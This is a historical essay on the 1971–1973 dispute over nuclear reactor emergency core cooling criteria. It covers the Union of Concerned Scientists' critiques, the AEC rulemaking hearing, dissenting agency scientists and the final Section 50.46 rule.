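The report's lack of new facts matters less than it may seem, because the AEC had kept the test results quiet for months and then played them down. UCS joined three facts that the AEC had not put side by side for the public: the model system had failed, designers relied on the same kind of computer code that had mispredicted its performance, and a core melt could have very large consequences. The nuclear profession took some notice, and *Nuclear News*, the American Nuclear Society's monthly magazine, reprinted part of the report in September.

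### Seventy-five miles downwind

In the July report, UCS calculated that if emergency cooling failed and the radioactive gases escaped, the cloud could kill people up to 75 miles downwind, in a strip up to two miles wide. Boston is roughly 40 miles from Plymouth. The cloud could injure people at 100 to 200 miles, with the lower figure applying in moderate rain. Land use would be restricted for at least 15 miles from the plant, and perhaps hundreds.

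UCS scaled up the results of the AEC's 1957 study, WASH-740, to the much larger reactors that were coming into operation. The basic reasoning is sound, because the stock of fission products in a core grows with its power. But the method carries over the older study's worst-case assumptions. A large fraction of the core's radioactive gases has to reach the open air, so the cooling system must fail and the containment building must also fail or leak badly. The cloud also has to stay close to the ground. UCS assumed a wind of 6.5 miles an hour and a temperature inversion, in which warm air lies over cooler air and keeps the cloud from rising and thinning out.

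UCS noted that inversions are common at night. But at 6.5 miles an hour, the cloud would take about eleven and a half hours to travel 75 miles, so the inversion would have to last most of the night and the wind would have to keep blowing in much the same direction. The deadly strip would cover at most 150 square miles, and the number of deaths would depend on where it lay and whether people had left. People at the far end would have hours to get away if somebody warned them. They might not see the danger, because UCS expected the cloud to become invisible long before it stopped being lethal.

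The 75-mile figure describes a bad accident in bad weather, not a typical core melt, and it includes no estimate of how likely either was. In the report, UCS argued that the AEC should weigh its confidence in the safeguards against an accident on this scale, which is a reasonable use of a worst case. But a television viewer who heard "likely to fail" and "75 miles" in the same broadcast could easily have missed that several other things had to go wrong in between.

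The AEC was in a poor position to complain about the extrapolation, because it had withheld Brookhaven's own update for larger reactors.

### The argument of the October critique

The interim criteria made UCS's task harder. Anyone could report a failed test, but challenging the criteria meant disputing the technical judgment of an agency with a quarter of a century of reactor research behind it. According to Primack and von Hippel, Ford, Kendall and MacKenzie thought they could do it because the case for the criteria depended on every step being right, so they had to understand only the weak ones. The two physicists were new to the engineering but knew the heat flow and fluid mechanics behind it. UCS published the critique in October 1971.

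UCS started from the fact that no one had ever seen an emergency cooling system work in a reactor that had lost its water. The AEC relied on computer codes, which UCS called "highly inadequate". The codes heavily simplified the reactor and had failed to predict the semiscale results.

The regulatory staff answered that the rig was unlike a reactor and that other experiments had roughly matched the calculations. This answers the claim that the codes were wrong fairly well, but it is less effective against the claim that nobody knew whether they were right, because a code can predict each part of an accident about right and still be wrong when the parts affect one another.

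The critics' best argument was that the core might not keep its shape. To calculate how well water would cool the fuel, the AEC assumed that the rods would stay straight and the channels between them would stay open. But in Oak Ridge's experiments, rods swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the 2,300°F that the interim criteria allowed. A core's calculated temperature could therefore stay within the limit even if the core had lost the open channels that the calculation assumed.

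The criteria required the core to keep a shape that water could cool. But an operator would show this by calculation, and a code that assumes the channels stay open can't be used to test whether they would close. UCS called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless" for this reason. The objection seems correct about the core's shape, but "meaningless" is too strong for the criteria as a whole, because the limits on temperature and on lost emergency water had real effects on some plants.

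Kendall tried to work out how bad the blockage could be. Using Oak Ridge's measurements, he estimated that about 85 percent of the fuel rods were "candidates" for blocking 70 to 100 percent of the coolant channels beside them. Some geometry helps to show what that range means. In a typical Westinghouse core of the period, the rods were about 0.42 inches across and stood 0.56 inches apart, measured from centre to centre. Each channel is the space left between four neighbouring rods, and its open area is

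A = p² − πd²/4

where p is the distance between centres and d is the width of a rod. With the rods at their normal size, A is about 0.175 square inches. If they all swell by a third, they touch, and A falls to about 0.067 square inches, so 62 percent of the channel is gone. Kendall's range begins a little beyond that point, where the softened rods press into one another and fill the corners that remain.

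This simple picture assumes that neighbouring rods swell at the same height. If one balloons near the top and the next near the middle, water can still get around them. Kendall had identified "candidates", meaning rods that could contribute to severe blockage. He had not shown that 85 percent of the core would be blocked at once, or that the core would melt if it were. He did not need to show either to dispute the AEC's claim of reasonable assurance that the core would stay coolable, because the AEC had assumed away the effect that most threatened cooling.

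UCS also argued that the 2,300°F limit was too high, which fits Oak Ridge's results on brittle cladding. Altogether, Ford, Kendall and MacKenzie had a strong case that the criteria were less conservative than the AEC claimed.

It is harder to say whether the AEC should therefore have stopped licensing. Primack and von Hippel acknowledge that people on all sides generally thought a serious pipe break at any particular reactor was very unlikely, and that utilities would lose millions for every month a finished plant stood idle. If such breaks were rare enough, a country could reasonably run some reactors with doubtful emergency cooling while it did the experiments. But neither side had a reliable estimate of how rare they were. The AEC had also relied on emergency cooling to justify large reactors, and dozens more plants were on the way. UCS's demand looks most reasonable for new licences,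 because delaying them would at least have kept the number of untested systems from growing.

### What Oak Ridge thought

In November 1971 Ford, Kendall and MacKenzie went to Oak Ridge to talk to the people who had done the fuel-rod experiments. Ford later testified that before the visit they had "no inkling whatsoever" that anyone inside the nuclear community shared their views. The Oak Ridge scientists generally agreed with their doubts about the interim criteria, and the three went home to Cambridge with more AEC documents.

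Donald Trauger, the laboratory's associate director, reported the visit on 24 November to Milton Shaw at the AEC. He said the laboratory had agreed to the meeting because of the group's technical publication and "professional integrity", but that Shaw should know about it because UCS was a party to the Pilgrim case. Trauger wrote that Kendall had shown the staff his independently reached 85 percent estimate and wanted to know whether he was using Oak Ridge's data properly, "which he was, within the limits of its accuracy". Trauger added that the visitors knew the published literature intimately and had become aware of "various deficiencies in the case for ECCS performance".

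Trauger's private assessment is better evidence of UCS's competence than press coverage. He was writing to Shaw, who controlled the money for his laboratory's reactor safety research, and he had little to gain by vouching for Shaw's critics. The AEC had cancelled the fuel-rod experiments in June, and critics who relied on the results made the cancellation look foolish. This may have given Oak Ridge a grievance and made its staff more welcoming to UCS, but it would not explain why Trauger told Shaw that Kendall had the numbers right. Trauger approved only Kendall's use of the data, with a caution about how accurate the data were. He did not endorse the claim that emergency cooling would probably fail or the call for a halt in licensing.

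William Cottrell, who had protested against the cancellation, wrote to the AEC on 6 December about his staff's doubts. By Walker's account, they worried that the 2,300°F limit would not prevent the cladding from becoming brittle under all conditions, and they asked how the criteria would preserve the core's shape. UCS had published both objections in October, but Cottrell drew a milder conclusion from them. He thought "the wide gaps in our knowledge" ruled out definitive criteria for the moment, and he offered to help improve the provisional ones.

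Ford and Kendall then visited the Battelle Memorial Institute in Ohio, which did reactor safety work for the AEC, and the Idaho site where the semiscale tests had taken place. Managers there were less helpful than those at Oak Ridge, but the scientists were willing to discuss their work. These conversations were probably more useful than the documents to a group with no laboratory or computer codes of its own, because the researchers could tell it which published numbers to trust.

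### Pilgrim, Indian Point and the national hearing

UCS made much less progress in the Pilgrim case, where it had started. It submitted thirty-one objections on radiation and safety. According to McGowan, the licensing board rejected seventeen of them as irrelevant, too general or plainly without merit, and UCS gave up three. The board set one for a hearing. It treated the remaining ten as challenges to the AEC's own regulations or to its criteria for emergency cooling. A licensing board had no authority to overrule the Commission's criteria, so it set the ten objections aside while it considered whether to refer them upwards. Boston Edison argued that the plant only had to conform to the interim criteria, and that it did.

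Other intervenors were already contesting the licence for the second reactor at Indian Point in New York. In November Ford joined the licensing board's hearing as a technical interrogator, questioning witnesses on technical points. In December the board told the AEC that it had serious questions about the technical and legal validity of the interim criteria, and that, given the uncertainties, it did not have enough information to grant the licence.

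The legal doubt arose because the Commission had adopted the criteria without a hearing. The Indian Point board referred two questions to an AEC appeal board. According to *Motion for Reconsideration and Alternatively to Certify Questions Involved to the Commission* (1972), the first was whether the Commission had followed proper procedure in putting the criteria into force. The Commission had hurried in June partly to reassure its licensing boards, so the referral was a considerable failure. It also gave intervenors at other plants an opening to raise the same objections.

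The AEC decided to deal with the whole issue in one national rulemaking hearing, a proceeding in which an agency writes a general rule instead of deciding a single case. McGowan dates the announcement to 26 November 1971, before the Indian Point board stated its doubts. A letter of 9 December from Myron Cherry (1971), a Chicago lawyer for the intervenors, supports this, since he refers to a 29 November meeting with AEC officials about the planned rulemaking. The board's statement therefore can't have caused the decision, although Primack and von Hippel present the decision as a response to the board's doubts. The AEC more likely acted because objections were building up in several cases at once, including those at Pilgrim and Ford's questioning at Indian Point. The board's later statement showed that the AEC's worry was justified.

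The decision removed emergency cooling from the Pilgrim hearing almost immediately. The licensing board ruled that UCS could now make its case nationally, which made the ten objections moot. The board spent 6 to 8 December on the one remaining issue. UCS later challenged the plant's licence in federal court and lost.

In exchange, UCS got a much larger audience and better-organised allies. Groups that had been fighting individual plants formed a coalition of about sixty members, the Consolidated National Intervenors, with UCS as its technical arm. The AEC at first proposed an advisory hearing. After negotiating with the coalition's lawyers, it agreed to base its decision on the hearing record and to let the parties cross-examine one another's witnesses. The five commissioners would still make the decision themselves, and they refused to let the intervenors subpoena documents or witnesses,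 a right that every party to a local reactor hearing had always had.

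## The hearing and the agency's own dissenters, January to July 1972

The national hearing, Docket RM-50-1, opened on 27 January 1972 in an auditorium at AEC headquarters and later moved to a rented office building in Bethesda, Maryland. McGowan describes the question as whether to amend the interim criteria or make them permanent. Ford and Kendall (1974) write in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* that no earlier hearing had let the public examine the AEC's safety policy and how the agency had made it. They were hardly neutral, but the hearing did become an inquiry into what the AEC had known when it issued the criteria in June 1971. The most damaging witnesses worked for the AEC or its laboratories.

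### The terms of the hearing

The regulatory staff defended the criteria. The four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities and the Consolidated National Intervenors also took part. The AEC appointed a three-member board, made up of AEC employees according to Ford and Kendall, to run the hearing and collect evidence for the commissioners. The AEC was therefore judging its own rule, largely on testimony from its own staff.

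Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, calls the hearing's style legislative rather than judicial. People at a legislative hearing mostly state their views, but here the witnesses testified under oath and the parties could question them. This mattered because several witnesses were far more critical in person than in their written statements.

Because the AEC had refused them subpoenas, the intervenors could question whoever came to testify but could not make anyone appear or hand over documents. They especially wanted to question the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which had reviewed the interim criteria before the commissioners issued them. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), the committee told the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, that the public should receive its advice only through written reports that "represent a consensus". It concluded that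 no member of the committee or its staff should take part in the hearing. The AEC kept the committee from testifying and refused to release its formal review of the criteria.

There is a reasonable case for this, because committee members may stop arguing freely in private if they expect a hostile lawyer to question them about their discussions. But a consensus letter also hides who disagreed and about what. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had not listed the provisions it doubted in its report of 7 January, and nobody at the hearing could ask which ones it meant. The AEC lost something too, because the committee had also given it a useful endorsement in that report. The committee thought that reactors of current design could operate "without undue risk" if the AEC applied the criteria properly.

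Some of the committee's doubts came out anyway when Stephen Hanauer, who had chaired the AEC's task force on emergency cooling, admitted under cross-examination that three of the ACRS members who knew most about the subject had expressed concerns about the criteria. The committee eventually submitted its views in writing. *ACRS 1972 Letter Reports*, an index kept by the AEC's successor agency, the NRC, lists a report on the docket dated 27 October 1972.

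### An economist asks the questions

Myron Cherry led the questioning for the intervenors, with Daniel Ford as his "technical interrogator". Lawyers for the manufacturers and utilities and members of the board objected that Ford was not qualified. Ford admitted he had never studied physics in college, but said his work with the UCS scientists enabled him to "ask the right questions". One board member called him an "instant expert". After nearly a full day on the issue, the board let him continue provisionally because the intervenors said they had nobody better. Henry Kendall and the other scientists could not attend regularly because they had classes to teach.

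The objection had some merit, because someone who doesn't understand a technical answer may not notice that the witness has evaded the question. But Ford's role was to question witnesses, not to supply evidence. For that he needed to know the AEC's own literature well enough to spot a gap between a witness's claim and the experiments behind it, and he had been reading that literature for nine months. Walker, who is often critical of the intervenors, concludes that Ford had learned enough to ask informed questions.

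Cherry's approach was rougher. Early in the hearing he complained that Hanauer had not volunteered some information about record-keeping, and said this attitude made him begin "thinking about perjury". The AEC's lawyers protested, and Walker writes that exchanges like this set the tone. The threat looks out of proportion to a dispute about record-keeping, especially since Hanauer later made candid admissions on more important points. But somebody had to press AEC employees, because few were likely to volunteer criticism of their superiors.

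### Where the documents came from

Cherry told a reporter that the AEC "leaks like a sieve", but only some of the papers that the intervenors used were leaked.

Much of the UCS library consisted of unclassified reports that Ford and his colleagues had collected during 1971. The reports contained the experimental evidence against the criteria, but very little about what the AEC's staff thought of it.

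Internal staff memos filled that gap. Cherry asked for them at the start of the hearing, and the board ruled against him. He then threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records but lets agencies withhold some, including certain internal memoranda. The AEC might have won part of such a case. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, the commissioners instead overruled their board and released most of what he wanted, apart from the ACRS review. The documents showed that staff members had serious doubts about the emergency systems and the interim criteria, and that some had put their doubts in writing before the criteria came out.

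Other letters, reports and memos were leaks in the usual sense, mailed in unmarked envelopes. Some people with access to AEC papers evidently wanted the intervenors to have them but did not want to be seen helping. It is hard to say which exhibits came this way.

A member of the AEC's legal staff handed Ford one sheet by mistake. It was headed "Hints At Being a Witness", and hint number 10 was "Never disagree with established policy." Lawyers routinely coach witnesses, often for harmless reasons, but staff members who followed this hint would have had to defend the AEC's policy whatever they thought of it. Schlesinger, however, telephoned Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and asked that the laboratory's witnesses present their views fully. A witness could reasonably have been unsure which instruction to follow.

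### Dissent on the regulatory staff

In one of the released memos, dated 1 June 1971, Morris Rosen and his deputy, Robert Colmar, gave Hanauer's task force their final comments on the interim criteria, which the AEC announced eighteen days later. Rosen headed the AEC branch that analysed how safety systems would perform.

Rosen and Colmar objected to the whole approach. The task force was writing a "prescription" that the AEC would apply to each vendor's computer code and then use the results to license plants. They argued that this made sense only if the codes were already definitive, but they read the codes' accumulated results as showing that the performance of the cooling systems "cannot be defined with sufficient assurance to provide a clear basis for licensing". If they were right, a lower temperature limit would not have solved the problem, because nobody could be sure that the codes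 predicted the temperature correctly.

They wrote that they had said this consistently, and the record of an ACRS meeting, apparently from 1970 or later, offers some independent support. Rosen told the committee that the codes could not predict what would happen after a large break in the inlet pipe. He added that a number of people familiar with the codes thought the results could not be believed. He did not expect anyone to solve the problem within a year.

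When the AEC eventually let the two men testify, they were blunter. Rosen submitted an eighty-page critique of the criteria. He was discouraged that the AEC was still disregarding the advice of many, and probably most, of the knowledgeable people available to the regulatory staff. He said the safety margins people had once believed in did not exist, while reactors kept getting more powerful. Colmar testified that he had learned of deficiencies in emergency cooling in February 1970, while correcting Westinghouse's misreading of its own computer programs. That was nine months before the first failed semiscale test. He called the interim criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" and wanted reactor power reduced somewhat until there was better experimental evidence.

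Rosen's "majority" was his own estimate, and he may have overestimated how many people agreed with him because his advice had been ignored. Colmar's date is more useful because it shows that the doubts about the codes did not depend on the small and unrealistic semiscale rig. The rig's failure made it much harder to dismiss people who already had other reasons to distrust the calculations.

Norman Lauben, a third doubter, had worked under Rosen and served on Hanauer's task force. While the task force members were testifying as a group, Cherry asked whether any of them could not personally support the official testimony, and Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He said that if one variable in the codes were 20 percent lower than assumed, a cooling system that met the interim criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses had testified that 20 percent was within the uncertainty of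 measurement. Lauben thought there was too little experimental data to justify the AEC's choice.

A rough calculation shows how such a small change could matter so much. Suppose the variable is the ease with which steam and water carry heat away from the cladding. The cladding stops getting hotter when it loses heat as fast as it gains it, and the rate of loss is

q = h × (T_cladding − T_steam)

where h measures how easily heat passes from the metal to the steam. If h falls by 20 percent and the fuel gives off the same heat, the temperature difference has to grow by a quarter, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Cladding that would have peaked at 2,300°F in steam at 300°F would then peak at 2,800°F, well past the limit. The reaction between zirconium and steam also speeds up sharply as the metal gets hotter. By the Baker-Just equation, the standard formula of the period, it runs about ten times as fast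 at 2,800°F as at 2,300°F for the same thickness of reacted metal, and this gives off still more heat.

The AEC's codes simulated a whole accident second by second, so the effect of a 20 percent error could be smaller or larger than in this simple case. But a cooling system that works only if an uncertain number is right has little margin.

Hanauer disagreed with Lauben and maintained that the criteria were conservative enough. Cherry then asked which of the two men understood this area better, and Hanauer answered, "I think Mr. Lauben does." Hanauer could still defend the criteria because he was judging all the assumptions together, and a pessimistic one elsewhere could make up for an optimistic one here. But he had conceded that the better expert on a crucial part of the calculation did not think that part was cautious enough.

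### Twenty-eight names from Oak Ridge

After the task force, the intervenors questioned the scientists whom the UCS group had met at Oak Ridge. Philip Rittenhouse, a metallurgist there, had done much of the work on fuel-rod failure that the AEC stopped funding in June 1971. His written testimony was bland, but on the stand he sharply criticised the criteria and said that a great many colleagues in the AEC's laboratories and at its headquarters shared his concerns.

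When someone asked Rittenhouse to back this up, he read a list of twenty-eight names into the record. He said he had worked with these people, or at least talked to them personally more than once, and that their reservations were "shared too generally for me to pass off".

The list is good evidence that doubt was common among specialists, and it is much harder to dismiss than Rosen's estimate because anyone could check the names. But it was not a survey. Rittenhouse chose people he knew, and there was no matching list of specialists who were satisfied with the criteria. The twenty-eight may also have had different doubts. One might have worried about swollen rods and another about the codes, and both might still have expected emergency cooling to work in most accidents.

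One of the names was William Cottrell. The intervenors put his letter of 6 December 1971 about the interim criteria into the record. Cottrell had sent it to Manning Muntzing, who had replaced Harold Price as the AEC's director of regulation. Soon afterwards, one of Cottrell's superiors at Oak Ridge had telephoned AEC headquarters to ask for the letter back, saying it was only a draft. Cottrell testified that it was not a draft and that it represented the views of several of the laboratory's safety experts.

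The attempt to retrieve the letter is perhaps more revealing than the letter itself. If a laboratory manager thought that even Cottrell's mild doubts should not stay in the AEC's files, then those files were probably an unreliable record of what the laboratory's scientists believed.

Weinberg wrote to Schlesinger on 9 February, two weeks after the hearing opened. He confirmed that he had told his witnesses to speak freely, even if some of their testimony conflicted with the criteria. He added that, having grown up in the business before computers dominated it, he had "a basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations", especially without full-scale experiments to check them. He acknowledged that such experiments were expensive, but pointed out that the government had been willing to test nuclear weapons at full scale.

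Weinberg also complained that the AEC had involved the national laboratories closely in preparing testimony to defend the criteria, but not in writing the criteria. I think this is the most useful criticism anyone made of the process in June 1971. The AEC was paying people to study fuel rods and cooling, and it could have asked them about a draft before it had a public position to defend.

### Censored reports and Milton Shaw

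Curtis Haire managed nuclear safety work at Aerojet Nuclear, the company that ran the AEC's reactor safety research in Idaho. On 4 April he told Cherry that his laboratory sent its safety reports to Milton Shaw's office for review before publication. In its reports on the failed semiscale tests, Aerojet had to remove almost all discussion of what the results meant for real cooling systems.

The next day Cherry asked Shaw, who was on the stand, whether his office was censoring the Idaho reports. Shaw said yes, if Cherry wanted to use that word. He thought reporting facts and avoiding speculation was a basic requirement for the AEC's contractors. Haire returned a day later and testified that the editing inhibited "free and open discussion" rather than correcting technical judgments. He believed that Shaw's division wanted to avoid the burden of answering the public's questions about nuclear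 safety. When asked who had told him so, he named Andrew Pressesky, Shaw's deputy for reactor safety.

Shaw's rule is partly defensible, because an agency may reasonably tell a contractor not to speculate from such an unrealistic rig. But the AEC ran the tests to learn about power reactors, so the engineers' views on what the results meant for those reactors were among the most useful things they could report. The editing also makes the published reports harder to interpret. Readers who saw Olson's warning against extrapolating to a reactor, for example, could not know what else the engineers might have written.

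Walker adds that Shaw had forbidden researchers working on the cooling experiments to discuss their work with regulatory officials. This was worse than the editing, because those officials were deciding whether reactors were safe enough to license.

Ford questioned Shaw on 6 April. Shaw had insisted that he wrote all of his testimony himself, that the criteria were adequate, and that no important experimental data were missing. Ford turned to page 22, where Shaw had described heat transfer during blowdown as one of the major areas in which the criteria were conservative. For this part of an accident, the criteria used the Groeneveld correlation, a formula, fitted to experimental data, that predicts how much heat passes from hot metal to the surrounding fluid. Ford asked whether the formula came from steady-state experiments, in which conditions stay constant, or from transient ones, in which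 they change quickly.

The question mattered because pressure and flow change drastically within seconds during blowdown. A formula based on steady conditions might still be pessimistic in such an accident, but somebody has to show that it is. Shaw asked to consult his sources before answering. He could not recall whether he had ever read the report that the AEC's policy statement cited for the formula. When Ford asked which documents he had consulted for his testimony, Shaw said he had been in the business for more than twenty years and could not name any.

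Ford then asked for the basic experimental source on heat transfer during reflooding. Shaw called this a detail. Ford asked whether Shaw had heard of FLECHT, the programme that produced the data, and Shaw replied that he thought he had started it. Ford asked how he could explain this, and the AEC's lawyer objected. The board's chairman upheld the objection, saying "much as I would like to hear the answer", and people in the room laughed. *Nucleonics Week* reported that the intervenors had "verbally floored" Shaw.

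His performance is very weak evidence about whether emergency cooling would work. A research director does not need to remember where every formula came from, and a better-prepared witness might have given good answers. But Shaw had presented the testimony as his own technical judgment, against that of specialists at Oak Ridge and in Idaho, and he could not say what it was based on.

### What happened to the dissenters

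Rosen lost his post early in January 1972, a few weeks before the hearing opened. The AEC made him an adviser to the head of reactor licensing, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Rosen said he had to "consider it as a promotion", although the new job left him only an oversight role in emergency cooling. He also said that if this sort of thing happened very often in an organisation, "you'd have to wonder". He later left the AEC.

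The AEC may have moved Rosen to get a persistent critic away from the subject, or the move may have been an ordinary reshuffle. It can't have been punishment for his testimony, which he had not yet given. Whatever the reason, the AEC removed the head of the branch that analysed emergency cooling from that work just as it was about to defend its criteria in public.

Haire lost his job after he testified, and Aerojet put him in charge of "program development". Primack and von Hippel record an official denial that this was a reprisal. The denial is hard to accept at face value, because Aerojet's president had warned that he could not guarantee the position of any employee whose comments "sour his relationship with the customer", which was the AEC. He said the company would try to find such a person another suitable post, which is more or less what happened to Haire.

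A member of Weinberg's staff told Primack and von Hippel that Shaw had insisted on a similar rule at Oak Ridge. Weinberg could protect people who had displeased Shaw only by moving them to parts of the laboratory that Shaw did not control. This account comes from one unnamed person, so it is weaker evidence than the Aerojet president's warning, but it fits what happened in Idaho.

This gave employees good reason to be careful, so the AEC could not treat their earlier silence as agreement. It does not prove that the AEC ordered a reprisal against any particular witness.

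### How much the testimony proved

Colmar had come to his doubts while checking a vendor's calculations, Lauben after varying an input to the codes, and Rittenhouse after watching fuel rods fail. They were therefore less likely to share a mistake than if they had all relied on the semiscale tests. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also asked for more work on most of the same problems in its *Report on Water Reactor Safety Research* (10 February 1972). It wanted better codes, more experiments on blowdown and reflooding, further study of how far damaged rods might block the flow of water, and more money for the regulatory staff to commission its own analyses.

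But the testimony did not show that emergency cooling would fail. Walker finds that most of the experts who shared Weinberg's distrust of the calculations thought the codes were too unproven for anyone to judge how conservative the interim criteria were, but did not call the criteria invalid. Under questioning by industry lawyers, some of the doubters admitted errors in their own calculations, and the corrections made the criteria look better.

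Weinberg's letter led Schlesinger to ask the regulatory staff which parts of the criteria were conservative and which were not. The staff listed more than twenty pessimistic assumptions or estimates and "a few nonconservative aspects", which included swelling of the cladding and collapse of the core. If the fuel lost its shape and water could not get through, pessimistic assumptions about other things might not help. The staff had now acknowledged the weakness that UCS had identified in October 1971.

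The testimony therefore supports UCS's doubts about the evidence, but not its July 1971 prediction that the systems were "likely to fail". The uncertainty about the codes lasted well beyond the hearing. An American Physical Society study quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (1975) found that no existing code could adequately describe the detailed flow in a reactor under abnormal conditions. The study also noted that many reactor designers considered the AEC's final requirements excessively conservative. The designers could be right even if the codes were inadequate, because a system may have plenty of margin even if nobody can calculate how much.

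The testimony was more conclusive about the AEC's conduct. Before the criteria came out, Rosen and Colmar had told the task force that the calculations could not support licensing decisions. The public learned of this only because Cherry threatened to sue. At first the industry called the disagreement "healthy". By 20 April, *Nucleonics Week* was reporting that the situation looked steadily more ominous for the AEC and the industry, and that Schlesinger was upset. His staff had assured him that the criteria were scientifically sound and conservative, and he now found both claims in doubt.

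The reactor manufacturers testified over the summer but, by Primack and von Hippel's account, produced no significant new evidence for the criteria. Their lawyers still had a chance to discredit the critics Kendall and Ford, who were due to testify in August.

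## From cross-examination to the final rule, August 1972 to December 1973

Henry Kendall and Daniel Ford took the stand in August 1972 to defend about 300 pages of written testimony. Lawyers again spent several days arguing over whether Ford was qualified, and this time the board let him testify only on the parts he had written. Myron Cherry, the intervenors' lawyer, objected that this was unfair to Kendall, because Ford had sat through the whole hearing and Kendall had not. The board overruled him, with some reason. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, Ford had gathered and sorted the references, but Kendall had done the technical analysis.

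### Two weeks of questions

The industry expected to win this part of the hearing. One of its lawyers said the intervenors had shown a "gross lack of confidence in their testimony", and an AEC staff member invited a *New York Times* reporter to watch Kendall fail. Kendall answered questions for nearly two weeks and lost fifteen pounds. He used some of the questions to argue that reactors might be less safe than he had claimed in his written analysis.

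Westinghouse, the largest American reactor manufacturer, questioned Kendall last. Its lawyer, Barton Cowan, disputed the accuracy of some quotations and then announced that he would test Kendall's expertise in twenty-four technical disciplines. He covered two, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, probably the two best suited to a physicist.

Primack and von Hippel admired Kendall, so their judgment that he suffered no serious setback carries somewhat less weight. He could also have withstood hostile questioning and still been wrong about reactors. But the manufacturers and utilities had a strong interest in finding a bad error in those 300 pages, and they had engineers who could look for one. If their lawyers could only quibble about quotations at the end, the analysis was probably competent.

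Cowan also asked whether the AEC's staff was better placed than UCS to judge reactor safety. Ford answered that the task force behind the interim criteria had relied on the manufacturers' data and analyses, and had ignored or never seen independent work at the AEC's own laboratories that led to different conclusions. He added that the staff was defending positions the AEC had already announced, and that the law had given the agency divided loyalties. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, had made a similar complaint in February about how the AEC treated the laboratories' work.

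Cowan then asked, "Is there any area in ECCS where anybody knows more than you two fellows?" Ford said he and Kendall would readily defer to the engineers who had spent their careers on emergency cooling. He saw part of his and Kendall's job as creating a forum where those engineers could get past the "bureaucratic manacles" that had kept them quiet. Kendall agreed that many witnesses knew far more facts about reactors than he did. He said the trouble with the Oak Ridge experts was "that they are not heard", whereas he and Ford were "in a position to be heard better than they".

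This is a fair description of what had worked so far, since the most damaging testimony had come from AEC employees and contractors. But Kendall and Ford also drew their own conclusions from the experts' doubts. William Cottrell of Oak Ridge had offered to help improve the criteria, while UCS wanted the AEC to stop licensing reactors. Anyone who speaks for experts who feel unable to speak also chooses which of their doubts to repeat and what to conclude from them. In this case the public could check those choices against the experts' own words, because several of them had testified.

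### What each side wanted at the end

After a second round of testimony late in 1972, the parties filed closing statements early in 1973. Three of the four reactor manufacturers argued that the AEC should relax the interim criteria because they were too conservative. General Electric would accept the criteria as they stood but opposed anything stricter. Kendall and Ford argued that nobody had enough experimental evidence to know how emergency cooling would behave. They concluded that the criteria were unjustified and that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors.

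The regulatory staff filed the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) on 16 April 1973, after reading the other statements. The staff maintained that the interim criteria were acceptable for interim use, but proposed a lower temperature limit, a new limit on oxidation, and calculations that dealt explicitly with swollen and burst fuel rods. It had first proposed most of these changes in October 1972.

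The staff also sent drafts of its October testimony to its consultants, then released the drafts, the consultants' comments and more than a hundred pages of notes from their discussions. This was a large improvement on June 1971, when the AEC's own laboratories had little part in writing the criteria. But the staff still described the disagreements on the record as "shadings of technical opinion", which understated what Rosen and Colmar had said.

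The intervenors complained that the hearing was too narrow because the Commission and its board had excluded evidence on the possible causes and likelihood of a loss-of-coolant accident. The staff replied that the hearing was only about whether the cooling system would control such an accident if one occurred. That is a sensible way to write a cooling standard. But when the commissioners published the final rule, they repeated their 1971 description of the accident as "highly unlikely", a claim that had not been examined at the hearing.

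The AEC had kept the members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) from testifying in person, but the committee answered the intervenors' written questions in October 1972, and its chairman swore to the answers. They largely repeated the committee's January 1972 judgment that the interim criteria were good enough for the time being.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave its closing view in a letter of 10 September 1973, *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems*. The committee found the staff's proposal acceptable and better than the interim criteria. It saw some evidence for the manufacturers' claim that the calculations could be less restrictive, but wanted more analysis and experiments before anyone relaxed the rules.

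The committee also wanted a major part of future research to go into better cooling systems. One of its examples was a system with so much water and so many independent parts that engineers could judge it without very complex calculations. This seems the best response anyone gave to Weinberg's distrust of computer codes. If nobody can predict a system's performance well enough, engineers can try to improve the prediction or build a system whose safety depends less on it. In its rule, the AEC mostly tried to improve the prediction.

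### The final criteria

The commissioners heard oral argument on 9 October 1973 and issued a 140-page opinion on 28 December. The hearing had taken 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. By Primack and von Hippel's account, the commissioners essentially adopted the staff's proposal. The AEC published the rule a week later as *Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems for Light Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Reactors* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). Section 50.46 of the AEC's regulations set five conditions that a plant had to meet, by calculation, for every size of pipe break:

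1. The cladding gets no hotter than 2,200°F.
2. Oxidation consumes no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
3. The reaction between the cladding and water or steam produces no more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
4. The core keeps a shape that water can cool.
5. Once the emergency system has cooled the core, it keeps the temperature low and removes decay heat for as long as the long-lived radioactivity requires.

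A new Appendix K set out how vendors had to do the calculation. Some of the most important changes were there.

| Subject | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final criteria, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation at the worst point | No number; cooling had to come before the cladding was too brittle | 17 percent of the wall |
| Total reaction with water or steam | 1 percent of the cladding | 1 percent of the possible hydrogen |
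| Shape of the core | Must stay coolable | Must stay coolable |
| Long-term cooling | Required | Required |
| Swelling and bursting of rods | No explicit calculation | Explicit calculation, with the temperature and oxidation limits applied at the damaged spot |
| Flow past the hottest rods during blowdown (pressurized-water reactors) | 80 percent of the core's average | Separate calculation for a region no larger than one fuel assembly |
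| Emergency water injected during blowdown | All lost | Lost until the vendor can show that water stays in the vessel |

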